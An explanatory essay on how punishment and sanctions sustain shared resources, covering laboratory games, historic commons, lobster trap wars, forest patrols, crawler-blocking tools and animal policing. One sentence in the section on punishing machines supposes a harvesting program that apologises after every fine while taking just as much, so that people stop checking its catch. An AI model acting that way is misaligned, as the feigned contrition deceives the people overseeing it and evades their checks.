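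The design also protected punishers from revenge. The computer didn't reveal who had assigned the points, and it shuffled the order of players on the screen each round, so nobody could identify a punisher. In a village or a real-time game, the target often knows who punished them. According to Janssen and colleagues, experiments that let people punish back found low levels of both punishment and cooperation.

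### When people punish cooperators

Ertan, Page and Putterman (2005) report that roughly 20% or more of the punishment in earlier experiments, including the 1992 commons game, was aimed at people who cooperated. Much of this may be revenge, since cooperators have the most reason to impose fines.

In 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter reported results from nearly identical public goods games in 16 cities. Participants in some cities punished almost only low contributors, while those in others punished high contributors just as much. Under the deterrence condition, punishing both equally gives nobody a reason to cooperate. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from about 18 of 20 tokens in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens.

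One remedy is to restrict whom people may punish. Ertan and colleagues let groups vote on whether members could punish low contributors, high contributors or both. No group ever voted to allow punishment of high contributors. Most eventually allowed punishment of low contributors, and these groups had high contributions and earnings. People who would misuse an unrestricted right to punish may still vote to restrict it, perhaps because they don't want to be targets themselves.

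### How long punishment takes to pay

Most of these experiments last only about ten rounds, which puts punishment at a disadvantage. People punish most at the start, when there are many free riders, while the gains from better cooperation build up later. If punishment leaves a group 60 tokens worse off in total over the first five rounds and 10 tokens better off in every round after that, the group is 10 tokens behind after ten rounds but 390 ahead after 50.

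Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton tested in 2008 whether punishment helps groups in games of 10 and 50 rounds. Groups with punishment earned less than groups without it in the 10-round game, but more in the 50-round game, because cooperation stayed high and people rarely had to punish.

A low net yield in a short experiment therefore doesn't prove that punishment is wasteful. But the result comes from a public goods game, where a bad start does no lasting damage. In the real-time harvesting game, the tokens were gone in 90 seconds, so a group would have had to learn restraint over many separate periods. A real stock might run out before the later gains arrive. Groups that talk first have less of this problem because they can agree on a rule at the start.

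### Punishing machines

People also punish targets that cannot suffer. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments with more than 6,000 participants, published in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*. Participants gave up their own money to punish algorithms that had treated them unfairly. They punished algorithms just as often as unfair humans and got about as angry at them.

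These experiments are about unfair treatment, not over-harvesting, but they bear on what punishment is for. Fehr and Gächter's participants punished strangers from whom they had nothing to gain. People who punish an algorithm also have nothing to gain, and the loss doesn't even hurt the target. Evidently, people will punish even when they don't expect it to improve anything.

A fine can't deter a target that follows a fixed policy, and such a fine isn't punishment by the biologists' definition. A player who fined a planted bot in the real-time harvesting game would lose one token, and the bot would lose two and keep harvesting as before.

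A fine could still work by changing someone else's behaviour. If a fishing robot's owner has to pay, the owner may reprogram it to catch less, and other harvesters who see the fine may hold back. In both cases, the deterrence condition applies to whoever can change their behaviour. A fine taken from the robot's own account, with no effect on the owner, does not meet this condition for anyone.

The evidence is mixed on whether punishing a machine gives people the same sense of closure as punishing a person. But participants could feel more strongly that justice had been done when the machine's reply sounded hurt or promised fairer offers. In a commons, a harvesting program could exploit this by apologizing after every fine and taking just as much the next day, and people satisfied by the apology might stop checking its catch.

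## Sanctions in real fisheries, forests and websites

People who share real pastures, forests and canals have to design their own sanctions, whereas participants in laboratory experiments usually get ready-made fines and a few dozen rounds at most to learn to use them. Some communities have had centuries to adjust their sanctions. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) examines mountain pastures and forests in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The youngest of these arrangements was more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000.

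Ostrom drew eight design principles from these cases, and two of the principles concern enforcement. The first is that the people who monitor the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to the users. The second is that sanctions are graduated, rising with the seriousness or repetition of the offence.

### Cheap fines and close watching

In three Japanese villages studied by the political scientist Margaret McKean, the mountain commons were closed except on set days. Most such villages hired "detectives", who patrolled on horseback in pairs. They could demand cash and sake from occasional offenders for their own use. The village kept the illegal harvest, and offenders had to pay to get back their tools and horses. For the worst offences, the village could shun or banish people. Most of these penalties aimed to change the behaviour of offenders who stayed in the community, but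 banishment removed them permanently.

The detectives also considered why someone had broken a rule. One of them came across thirty people, including heads of leading households, cutting poles before the official opening day. They needed the poles for their vegetables and thought the headman had set the date too late. Their fine was a donation to the village school.

Unusually detailed records survive from the Spanish town of Castellón, where farmers took turns drawing water from shared canals and guards fined those who took water illegally or damaged other people's property. The surviving books list 441 fines for 1443 and 499 for 1486. The rules allowed heavy fines, but actual fines were a few pennies at most and varied with the offence and probably with the farmer's ability to pay. About two thirds of the people fined in a year appeared in the book only once.

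Ostrom estimated how often farmers stole water. About 1,000 households each had some 25 opportunities a year, or 25,000 in total, and the books record about 200 thefts, a rate of 0.8%. Even if guards missed three thefts out of four, the rate would be only 3.2%. The estimate probably overstates the temptation, since a farmer whose fields were already wet had little reason to steal. Still, it suggests that most farmers kept to their turns most of the time.

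The fines alone can't explain this. In a dry season, stolen water could save a whole crop. Suppose it saves crops worth 100 pennies and the fine is 3. A thief would still be 97 pennies ahead after paying the fine, so a farmer who cared only about money would steal even if detection were certain.

### Why small penalties may be enough

Offenders who are caught can lose more than the fine. A guard who arrives in time stops the theft, so the offender gains nothing. The Japanese villages also took away the gain, by confiscating the illegal harvest. Neighbours hear about the offence too, and a bad reputation can last much longer than the effect of a fine.

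Ostrom explains the value of small fines mainly by their effect on people who aren't tempted to cheat at the moment. She borrows the idea of "quasi-voluntary compliance" from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who used it for taxpayers. It means that people choose to follow a rule as long as they believe that it works and that most others follow it too. They don't want to be the only ones holding back. A small fine reassures them by showing everyone that guards are watching.

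A farmer who normally follows the rules but steals once to save a crop may resent a heavy fine and become less willing to cooperate. Someone who steals repeatedly is a greater threat, because others may conclude that they are being exploited. Graduated sanctions therefore punish repeat offenders more heavily than first-time offenders.

Communities also varied how strictly they enforced the rules. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka broke them, sneaking onto the commons at night and cutting oversized trees. Inspectors kept quiet because they sympathised and thought the problem would pass, and the commons survived. In the village of Shiwa, where a single break in a dike during a drought could do serious damage, all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night, watching one another as well as everyone else.

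Monitoring can be a second-order free-riding problem, but in many of these systems it took almost no extra effort. On a canal where farmers take turns, the farmer waiting to go next can see whether the current one takes too long. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed families to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed over the winter. Somebody had to count the cows anyway, because each family's share of the cheese depended on the number it sent.

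Enforcers often also received a share of the fines. The official in Törbel kept half, and in Castellón a third went to the accuser and the rest to the official in charge of the canal. Casari and Plott tested a similar Alpine arrangement in the laboratory. Fines in Castellón were only a few pennies, so the accuser's share was small, but ordinary farmers still brought about a third of the cases. They may have cared more about the water, since a theft upstream could delay or shrink their own supply.

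The Spanish fines protected each farmer's turn to take water rather than a stock that had to regrow. Taking water out of turn hurts the neighbours but doesn't reduce next year's rain. The pastures and forests are more like an orchard that can die, and Ostrom found that they too had lasted for centuries under heavy use.

### Do the principles hold in other places?

Ostrom based her principles mainly on commons that had survived, which she compared with several that had failed. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) tested the principles much more broadly in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*. They reviewed 91 studies published after her book and coded 77 cases as successes or failures where the outcome was clear. They also recorded whether each community met each principle, leaving the entry blank if the study didn't give enough information.

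| Condition | Successful cases that met it | Failed cases that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules about who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Monitors present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |

All four conditions were more common in successful commons than in failed ones, but the difference was largest for having monitors who were users or were accountable to users. The evidence for graduated sanctions was weaker, because four successful commons lacked them and seven failed commons had them.

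Two community forests in Nepal show why it can matter who pays and supervises the guards. In one, the forest's users paid the guards and checked their work. In the other, local authorities paid the guards, the users didn't supervise them, and people had begun to take too much timber by the end of the study.

Unenforced sanctions may also explain some of the failures. Three communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra all had graduated penalties for misusing the forest, but only the successful one enforced them strictly.

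These comparisons can't establish that monitoring or sanctions caused the success. In a study of 95 Indian forest communities that Cox and colleagues discuss, forests with guards were in worse condition than those without. The researchers attributed this to villagers hiring guards and imposing more fines when their forests were already in poor condition. Comparing forests by their number of fines could therefore make useful enforcement look harmful.

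According to FAO's *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems*, the literature agrees unanimously that an effective sanction system is a major reason for success in managing common-pool resources, but the later literature is not unanimous. Some of the critics that Cox and colleagues cite argue that communities with strong social ties don't need sanctions. In Zimbabwe's Nkayi District, people preferred to spend their time negotiating agreement about water. The village that seemed to manage its water best also cooperated a lot through church groups, savings clubs and shared labour.

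Historical records from several European countries also raise doubts about graduated sanctions. *Taking sanctioning seriously*, which draws on several centuries of these records, found that commoners who could govern their own resources used fewer sanctions than those who couldn't. They used sanctions mainly to protect the resources most vulnerable to overuse, and kept graduated penalties mostly for immediate threats. This evidence supports graduated sanctions less strongly than the simulations in which planners or voters choose the fines, but it fits the idea that a community should concentrate enforcement where violations do the most damage.

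### Cutting lobster traps in Maine

Trap cutting in Maine's lobster fishery, which the anthropologist James Acheson began studying in the 1970s, is probably the human practice most like the attacks in artificial commons. Lobster fishers leave traps on the sea floor, each tied by a line to a floating buoy. The law requires only a state licence, but in practice a newcomer also has to be accepted by the local "harbour gang", a group of fishers who treat a stretch of water as their own. These territories are usually smaller than 100 square miles and have no legal standing.

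The gangs' response to an intruder tends to escalate. It may begin with a verbal warning, or someone may tie a couple of half hitches around the intruder's buoy or leave the trap doors open. If the intruder stays, someone cuts the lines so that the owner can no longer haul up the traps. The early steps take little effort and make clear what the intruder should change, unlike the unexplained fines in the real-time harvesting experiment.

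Cutting the line to an intruder's trap works like a partial time-out. The intruder loses that trap but can keep fishing with the others, so someone who loses 40 of 400 traps has lost a tenth of their fishing capacity. The loss can deter the intruder from coming back, and it also reduces their catch until they replace the traps.

The victims often retaliate, and the attacks can escalate. The Brown Political Review, a student magazine, describes a trap war in which 15 fishers lost equipment worth about $350,000. In 1993, trap cutting, death threats and vandalism in Portland Harbor led to a 90-day emergency curfew. Witnesses rarely come forward because they expect further retaliation.

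#### Punishing the attackers

Trap cutting is illegal, so the state in turn tries to punish the people who do it. Most cutting happens in fog, and officers have trouble reaching an island without every nearby fisher knowing. Maine made cutting a civil offence instead of a criminal one, mainly because civil cases need less proof. But the Bangor Daily News' *Calming wild waters* (2010) reports that juries acquitted defendants twice in one year even though officers had seen men cutting lines. A marine patrol lieutenant thought the jurors were unwilling to convict because the defendant would lose his licence for three years.

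If he was right, a harsher penalty made punishment less likely, so raising the loss L in the deterrence condition reduced p, the chance of suffering it. A three-year ban that juries impose in one case out of ten takes away fewer fishing days on average than a one-year ban they impose in half.

#### Whether defended areas hold more lobster

Acheson distinguished two kinds of territory. In "nucleated" areas, fishers strongly defend the water near their harbour, but their claim weakens with distance and several gangs fish the outer parts. In "perimeter-defended" areas, often around islands, they defend the whole area up to a sharp boundary. Fewer boats fish these areas, and Acheson found that fishers there caught more lobsters per trap, and larger ones.

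This supports the view that attacks can protect a stock by excluding harvesters. Lobsters would be more plentiful where fewer boats fished, even if no one inside the boundary showed restraint. Some island crews also agreed to limit their traps or their season, which makes sense if the lobsters they leave are likely to be theirs later. The armed agent in the apple game had the same incentive.

The comparison isn't an experiment, though, and defended islands may have had better lobster grounds to begin with. Boats that can't fish there may also put more pressure on other waters, as the unarmed agents did outside the armed agent's territory. To know whether trap cutting helps the whole fishery, researchers would have to compare a coast's total stock with and without it.

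The attacks are also hard to describe as punishment for over-harvesting. An intruder who sets ten traps breaks the gang's rule, while a member who sets hundreds may not. During one feud among about 12 boat crews in Portland Harbor, a marine patrol officer told the Bangor Daily News that the crews were competing for a limited area. Lobster prices were low, so they needed to catch more. These crews attacked rivals to get a larger share, like the learning agents that began to fire when apples were scarce.

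Defending a territory also depends on equipment. *Capturing the Commons* explains that the territorial system worked mostly near the shore and was weak or absent further out. When fishers got larger and better-equipped boats, many began to set traps in offshore areas where several harbours had fished, or where nobody had. A larger area is harder to watch, so a gang is presumably less likely to notice any single intruder as boats travel further.

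### Who patrols the forests of Ethiopia

Ostrom's explanation depends on people who cooperate as long as others do. *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld, 2010) tested whether groups with more such people have healthier forests. It covered 49 groups in Ethiopia that manage their own forests.

Members played a public goods game for money, stating in advance how much they would contribute for each amount the other player might contribute. This separates a person's willingness to cooperate from their guess about what the other player will do, whereas an ordinary contribution reflects both. Conditional cooperators give more when the other player gives more, and free riders give nothing whatever the other player does.

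The researchers then compared the share of conditional cooperators in each group with the state of its forest, which they measured by the number of young trees likely to grow into useful timber. They also asked members how much time they spent on patrol. Groups with more conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully, and patrolling was one of the main ways these members enforced cooperation.

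People who patrol give up time they could use to farm or earn money. Patrols therefore bring back the problem of second-order free riding, and the study suggests that conditional cooperators help to solve it by patrolling more than they would out of self-interest alone. This is some of the best evidence that behaviour in a laboratory game is related to how people treat a real commons.

The results don't show how patrols protected the trees. Patrols could have deterred people from cutting them, stopped thefts in progress or kept outsiders away. The results also don't rule out reverse causation, since people may become more willing to cooperate after years in a well-run group.

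*The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management* examines whether formal rules can replace this willingness to cooperate. It finds that groups had the best forests when they had both rules on using the resource and values that favoured cooperation. The analysis tries to account for the possibility that these groups were better from the start. Sanctions such as fines may therefore achieve little unless a rule sets out what to enforce and enough members are willing to watch the forest.

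### Is costly punishment rare outside the laboratory?

Fehr and Gächter's participants paid to punish strangers they were unlikely to meet again. Some researchers concluded that "strong reciprocity", a willingness to cooperate and punish free riders even at a net personal loss, helps to explain human cooperation in general. Theories of "weak reciprocity" instead explain cooperation by its long-term benefits and by ways of deterring free riders that require little sacrifice.

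Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity, weak or strong?*, accepts that costly punishment raises cooperation in experiments, but argues there is no evidence that the small egalitarian societies anthropologists study depend on it. Historical studies show that people in real social dilemmas usually rely on institutions that coordinate punishment, reduce the burden on those who punish, and extend the period over which people expect to cooperate.

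Ostrom's cases mostly fit this description. In Valencia, a farmer can take a complaint to a court of canal officials instead of confronting a neighbour alone. The court has met every Thursday for centuries and settles such disputes without lawyers. Guards are paid to catch offenders, and farmers expect to share the same canal for decades. Each of these makes punishment less of a sacrifice than it is for a laboratory participant who pays to fine a stranger.

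People in small communities can also gossip about a free rider, tell them off or refuse to work with them, and two people with few shared interests often go their separate ways. In experiments, people in small-scale societies are the least likely to punish someone for how they treated a third person. Most artificial commons lack options such as gossip and avoidance. An agent in the apple game can't complain, refuse to cooperate or leave the orchard, so the only response its designers have given it is the kind that Guala thinks is rare.

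Trap cutting is at most a partial exception. Private individuals do it and risk retaliation, but they belong to a gang with known boundaries, so the practice is somewhat coordinated. They also gain directly when a competitor leaves, so it doesn't show that people will sacrifice their own income just to uphold a norm.

The Ethiopian patrols are a harder case for Guala, because members spend a lot of time on them and conditional cooperators seem to use them to make others cooperate. But watching a forest isn't the same as punishing someone at a loss to oneself. The patrollers also depend on the forest and will meet the same people for years, so they may gain from patrolling in the long run.

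Casari (2012), in *Weak reciprocity alone cannot explain peer punishment*, replied that the field evidence isn't easy to interpret. He argued that people's concern for others, and not only their long-term interests, probably also affects punishment outside the laboratory. Under the Alpine rules he had tested, inspections could pay for themselves, so an observer in a real village couldn't have told from a record of fines whether the inspectors acted out of greed or spite.

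The field evidence also needs careful interpretation because people rarely have to carry out a threat that works. An anthropologist visiting one of the laboratory groups that voted for their own fines might have seen few fines and concluded that they were unimportant. Testing whether fines matter would require seeing what happens when people lose the ability to punish.

In *Strong reciprocity is real* (2012), his response to the commentators, Guala agrees that the missing evidence doesn't rule out costly punishment as a cause of cooperation, and that people have the motives the experiments reveal. But he argues that nobody has shown that these motives sustain cooperation in the field without some form of coordination. The evidence here seems to support him. The enforcement that lasted for centuries was organised and inexpensive, and trap cutting shows how quickly private attacks can turn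 into feuds.

### Crawlers that overload websites

Some common-pool resources now have automated harvesters. AI companies collect text and images with crawlers, programs that load web pages automatically. Reading a page doesn't use it up, but each request takes some of the server's capacity and leaves less for other visitors. This capacity is available again as soon as the requests stop, so no stock has to regrow.

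In April 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth used to download images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of bots. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the traffic that uses the most resources, since they load many rarely read pages that aren't stored close to the reader.

Some countermeasures exclude crawlers. The developer Xe Iaso released Anubis in January 2025 after Amazon's crawler overloaded a personal code server. Anubis makes each visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before a page loads. A single reader barely notices this, but the work adds up for a crawler that loads millions of pages. Other tools are closer to an attack because they waste the crawler's resources. Nepenthes traps crawlers in an endless maze of useless pages, and Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, announced in March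 2025, leads suspected bots into AI-generated pages.

There are some measurements of how well exclusion works. Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, reported in 2024 that blocking AI crawlers had cut the bandwidth for its downloadable files by about 75%, from 800 to 200 gigabytes a day. The figure covers only one site, and the crawlers may have moved to others. Exclusion can also stop working. In August 2025, the code-hosting site Codeberg said that crawlers had learned to solve the Anubis puzzles.

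Evidence that the traps reduce crawling is harder to find. Cloudflare's announcement didn't compare how many real pages crawlers loaded with and without the maze. Trapping a crawler helps the site only if the crawler would otherwise have been loading real pages, and an operator with enough computers can send another one. The wasted resources could deter the operator, but only if they outweigh what the operator gains by crawling the site.

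## Punishment and policing among animals

Some animals and plants harm others in response to what those others did. Biologists use a definition that Clutton-Brock and Parker set out in 1995, under which such an act is punishment only if the cheat's better behaviour eventually makes up for what the punisher lost. For example, an animal might give up 2 units of food to attack a cheat that has been taking 1 unit a day from it. The animal gains overall if the cheat then stops taking food for more than two days.

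The definition therefore requires deterrence. An attack that only removes a harvester or keeps a rival away does not count as punishment. According to Raihani and Bshary, some researchers also include acts that require no sacrifice from the punisher, such as withholding help from a cheat. The two prefer the narrower definition because it is easy to explain how such acts evolved. By that standard, two of the best-studied cases, in insects and in plants, may not be punishment.

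### Few cases involve a shared stock

Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology*, sort shared resources in nature by where they come from. Some, such as food, exist before anyone uses them. Some, such as the joint work of an insect colony, exist only because individuals cooperate. Others exist only because individuals refrain from competing. For example, if all the plants in a field stayed short, they would get as much light as if they all grew tall and could put more growth into seeds, but any plant that grew taller would shade its neighbours.

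Only a resource that already exists can be over-harvested like the apples in the orchard. Viruses over-harvest when they multiply so fast that they destroy the bacteria they live on. Chimpanzees at Ngogo in Uganda have hunted red colobus monkeys almost to local extinction. But neither example comes with evidence that over-harvesters are punished.

Rankin and colleagues count insect colonies and plant-microbe partnerships among the resources that cooperation creates. Cheats there withhold work, as in a public goods game, so these cases are only analogies for a commons with a stock. The chimpanzee experiments described below are a much closer match because the animals share a supply they can destroy.

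A resource's survival isn't evidence of punishment either. Relatives may hold back because they share genes with those who would suffer from its depletion. Taking more can also bring less and less benefit. For example, an animal with a huge territory can't travel fast enough to collect all the food in it.

### Insects that eat each other's eggs

Workers in many species of ant, bee and wasp have working ovaries but don't lay eggs. They could have sons without mating, because males develop from unfertilised eggs. When a worker does lay an egg, the queen or other workers often kill it, usually by eating it, and in some species workers also attack the worker that laid it. Biologists call this policing.

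Policing can benefit a worker's own genes. The table gives the chance that a gene picked at random from a worker is also in a particular male through shared descent, assuming each of the queen's mates fathers the same number of workers.

| Number of males the queen mated with | Worker's own son | Queen's son | Another worker's son |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
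| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

If the queen has mated with k males, the value in the last column is 0.125 + 0.25/k. Each worker would do best by raising her own sons. But when the queen has mated with more than two males, a worker shares more genes with the queen's sons than with other workers' sons, so she gains by replacing the other workers' eggs with the queen's. With fewer mates, workers can still gain from policing if egg-laying workers make the colony less productive.

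Policing also makes laying less worthwhile. Suppose a worker who lays an egg neglects work that would have raised one of the queen's sons. If policing destroys a share e of workers' eggs, laying pays only if

0.5 × (1 − e) > 0.25

In this example, laying is no longer worthwhile once policing destroys half of the eggs. *When Resistance Is Useless* (Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks, 2004) develops much fuller models of this kind and argues that policing can explain why, in many species, very few workers even try to reproduce.

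Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, compared species and found that a smaller share of workers laid eggs where policing was more effective. According to *Scientists study insect 'egg police'* (2006), the comparison covered nine wasp species and the honeybee, all with a single queen per colony. Wenseleers and Ratnieks conclude that workers' altruism is largely enforced.

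A comparison of ten species can't establish cause and effect, because policing might be more effective where few workers lay eggs, since there are fewer eggs to find. But there is some evidence of what happens without effective policing. Cape honeybee workers can evade it, and Rankin and colleagues describe colonies that collapse because these workers stop helping and reproduce instead. In *Melipona* bees, more females become queens than is best for the colony, though the colony survives.

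Eating a worker's egg removes her gain but leaves her free to lay again, much like the Japanese villages' confiscation of illegal harvests. Laying becomes rarer over many generations even if workers don't learn from the loss, because those that waste effort on doomed eggs pass on fewer copies of their genes. Fines in the simulated fishery worked similarly.

Second-order free riding is also a smaller problem here than in most human commons. As Rankin and colleagues point out, a worker loses little or nothing by eating an egg, so she gains hardly anything by leaving it to others.

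### Plants that cut off unproductive bacteria

Soybeans and other legumes house bacteria called rhizobia in nodules, which are small swellings on their roots. The bacteria fix nitrogen, turning nitrogen gas into a form the plant can use, and the plant supplies them with resources in return. Fixing nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could use to multiply. One plant usually houses several strains, so a strain that fixed nothing could live off the work of the others.

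To test whether plants respond to such cheating, researchers replaced the air around soybean roots with a mixture of argon and oxygen, which cut nitrogen fixation to an estimated 1% of normal. They did this to whole plants, to half of a plant's roots, and to single nodules. The last two tests show whether a plant treats some of its nodules differently from others.

Bacteria that couldn't fix nitrogen reproduced about half as much as those that could. Within 48 hours, the oxygen level inside their nodules had fallen further than in nodules surrounded by normal air, so the plant may impose the sanction by restricting oxygen. The bacteria might instead have reproduced less because they were short of nitrogen themselves, but the researchers thought this unlikely. They estimated that even 1% of normal fixation would have provided enough nitrogen for the bacteria to quadruple during the ten-day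 test on single nodules.

The plants also seem to adjust their sanctions to how much nitrogen the bacteria fix. Kiers (2006) set fixation at about 1%, 17%, 33%, 50% and 100% of the bacteria's potential and found that bacteria that fixed more also reproduced more. Plants given extra nitrate imposed harsher sanctions, perhaps because they had another source of nitrogen and needed the bacteria less.

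Not every experiment has found sanctions. *Experimental and modelling approach to the legume-Rhizobium interaction* reports a test on soybeans that housed both a normal strain of bacteria and a mutant unable to fix nitrogen. Bacterial survival in the nodules gave no evidence that the plants penalised the mutant.

Another puzzle is why cheating bacteria are still common in some soils. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* suggests that they escape by sharing nodules with better partners, and reports that such mixed nodules are common in wild lupines. If a plant restricts oxygen to a whole nodule, it may harm the cooperators along with the cheats. Both then face the same chance of punishment (p = q), so the deterrence condition, (p − q)L > g, fails because the cheat still saves the energy needed to fix nitrogen.

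The plant's sanctions reduce the number of descendants that cheating bacteria leave, which makes cheating rarer in later generations. They don't deter individual bacteria, because bacteria can't anticipate a sanction. The plant also gains right away if it stops spending resources on nodules that give it nothing. This gain makes the behaviour easy to explain, but it also means the plant may never make the sacrifice that the narrower definition of punishment requires.

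### Cleaner fish that lose a client

Cleaner fish eat parasites off other reef fish, called clients, but they prefer to eat the clients' protective mucus, which harms the clients. Raihani and Bshary describe how clients punish cleaners for eating mucus, and how a male cleaner punishes a female for eating it when the two serve the same client.

When a female cleaner fish bites a client, the client may leave, and her male partner loses his meal too. He can therefore benefit from chasing her, even though he wasn't bitten and the chase looks like punishment on the client's behalf. Suppose each bite loses him 3 parasites, and chasing her uses as much energy as he gets from one. He gains from the chase if it prevents at least one bite. Because he has only one partner, he gets a large share of whatever her restraint saves, whereas a guard in an orchard with twelve agents gets only a twelfth.

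Cleaner fish are probably the clearest animal example of deterrence. If the client has already left, chasing the female frees no food for the male, so he can gain only if she behaves better with later clients. The client resembles a patch with one apple left, because one greedy bite can end the supply for both fish. Unlike a patch, however, it doesn't regrow, and the cleaners depend on its willingness to stay.

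Fish can also benefit others by defending themselves. Sabre-tooth blennies are parasitic fish that attack other reef fish. In *Individual Differences in Foraging Strategies of Parasitic Sabre-Tooth Blennies*, the most closely studied victim species responded aggressively more than 60% of the time. If retaliation makes a blenny switch to another species, the victim protects itself, and other members of its species benefit without doing anything.

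However, according to the paper, some blennies are very likely to switch species whether or not a victim punishes them. Chasing such a blenny achieves nothing, even if it then leaves. Similarly, an agent in the apple game that harvests less after a time-out might have done so anyway.

### Chimpanzees with a supply they can destroy

In *Chimpanzees overcome the tragedy of the commons with dominance*, Koomen and Herrmann (2018) gave pairs of chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary a supply that renewed itself unless they took too much. In the first experiment, mango juice dripped into a tube that both animals could drink from. If the level fell below a marked line, a plug opened and the rest drained away.

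To keep its own supply going, a chimpanzee had to drink at about half its preferred rate. When two shared a supply equally, each had to drink at about a quarter of its preferred rate. Only three of the 18 chimpanzees trained for the task learned to do it alone.

The second experiment was easier to understand and used 16 chimpanzees. Every ten seconds, four pieces of carrot slid down a chute that rested on a rod. Either animal could grab eight more pieces from the top of the rod, but pulling the rod made the chute drop, which put all later deliveries out of reach. A chimpanzee that got half of each delivery would collect eight pieces from the first four deliveries and could still take the rod later. If its partner grabbed the rod first, it would lose both the later deliveries and the pieces on the rod.

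| | Separate supplies | Shared supply |
|---|---|---|
| Juice: average time before collapse | 14 min 6 s | 6 min 38 s |
| Carrots: average time before collapse | 4 min 49 s | 1 min 44 s |

The chimpanzees destroyed shared supplies much faster than separate ones, even though they sat side by side in both conditions. As they practiced with the carrots, pairs with separate supplies learned to wait longer, while pairs with a shared supply grabbed the rod sooner.

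The shared carrots lasted longer when partners tolerated each other less at feeding time. In these pairs, the subordinate seemed to leave the rod to the dominant animal, but the evidence was only suggestive (p = 0.078). Juice also tended to last longer when one partner drank much more than the other (p = 0.067), but this result comes from only three animals.

These results look most like exclusion, because one animal gained control of a resource that was nominally open to both. But the dominant animal didn't have to use force, since bars separated the two and the subordinate could always reach the food. The subordinate presumably held back because it had learned to avoid conflict. If so, the threat of conflict deterred it from competing, whether or not it would have over-harvested.

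The dominant animal gained directly, like the armed agent that guarded part of the orchard. The subordinate's restraint also preserved the supply, but left the subordinate with less. Koomen and Herrmann contrast this with six-year-old children, who did best in a similar experiment when they shared equally.

Dominance may matter less in larger groups. *When the Boss Eats Last* describes an experiment in which 15 chimpanzees in Leipzig could use sticks to eat from a pool of yogurt. The sticks also held up the lid, so the chimpanzees lost the yogurt if they removed every stick. Groups of four did better than pairs.

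According to the Max Planck Society's *Chimpanzees are better at solving resource dilemmas in larger, more tolerant groups*, the yogurt lasted longer when the highest-ranking animal was the one without a stick. A dominant animal can therefore help preserve a supply by giving up its own share as well as by discouraging others. Tolerant groups did best in that study, but tolerant pairs did worse in the carrot experiment, so the effect of tolerance seems to depend on group size or the details of the task.

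### Thefts from oneself and from others

In *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, Jensen, Call and Tomasello found that captive chimpanzees retaliated when another stole their food, knocking it away from the thief, but not when the other merely ended up with more. Unlike the envious agents in Harvest, the chimpanzees were therefore responding to what the other animal did, not only to how much it had.

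Destroying the food takes away the thief's gain without giving the victim anything. The victim could benefit later if the thief learned to leave the victim's food alone, but retaliation alone isn't evidence that the thief learns this. *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* notes that some researchers prefer to call such behaviour in animals "harassment", because it often has an immediate effect but no clear long-term one.

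Riedl, Jensen and colleagues (2012), in *No third-party punishment in chimpanzees*, tested whether chimpanzees would also punish a theft from another chimpanzee. A bystander could collapse a food tray to stop a thief from reaching stolen food. According to *The emergence of human prosociality*, bystanders didn't punish the thief even when they ranked above it and the victim was a relative. Fear of a stronger thief therefore can't explain the result.

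This matters for a commons because over-harvesting usually harms everyone a little. If animals punish only when they directly lose something themselves, one that strips a distant food source might go unpunished even though it harms the whole group. Riedl and colleagues suggest that punishing on behalf of others may have evolved in humans after their ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The experiment fits this idea, but it concerned thefts of food from one victim, and chimpanzees might behave differently when a theft threatens a supply they use themselves.

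### Is animal punishment self-interested?

Most of these attackers gain something for themselves. A policing worker helps males that share more of her genes, a plant saves resources, and a male cleaner protects later meals. Punishment can also benefit the attacker at everyone else's expense. *Human and nonhuman norms* reports that brown-headed cowbirds, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests, destroy the whole nest if the owner rejects the egg. The attack depends on what the owner did, but it enforces the cowbird's exploitation of the owner.

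Rank also affects which animals punish. *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* notes that animals that punish are mostly dominant members of their group, who control its resources and benefit most when others cooperate. They may also have less to fear from retaliation. *No evidence for punishment in communally nursing female house mice* found that female mice that nurse their young together didn't punish lazy partners. Rank could help explain this, since a mouse that punished an equal partner would risk a fight. The paper's discussion suggests that punishment evolves more easily in groups with a steep hierarchy.

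Vervet monkeys are a possible exception. During encounters with other groups, females punish males who don't take part. If a punished male then joins in, every female in his group could benefit, while only the one who attacked him bears the risk. But Raihani and Bshary report that males punish females for starting attacks, so each sex may be pursuing its own interests rather than enforcing a rule that benefits the whole group.

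The best counter-example comes from chimpanzees that break up fights between others in their group. *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees* (2012) found that only the two highest-ranking males did this in one group, but high-ranking females did too in three other groups. The interventions were rare but more common when a group was unstable. The paper suggests that they mainly make the group more stable and may reflect concern for the community.

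Some animals step into others' conflicts without taking a side, which is hard to explain as revenge or competition for food. High-ranking animals may still gain more than others from a stable group, since disorder could threaten their position. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to find animals that intervene when they have nothing to gain from stability.

Breaking up a fight also isn't necessarily punishment, because it can stop the harm without making either fighter worse off. These interventions concern fights rather than food, so they don't show that chimpanzees would give up anything to protect a shared stock.
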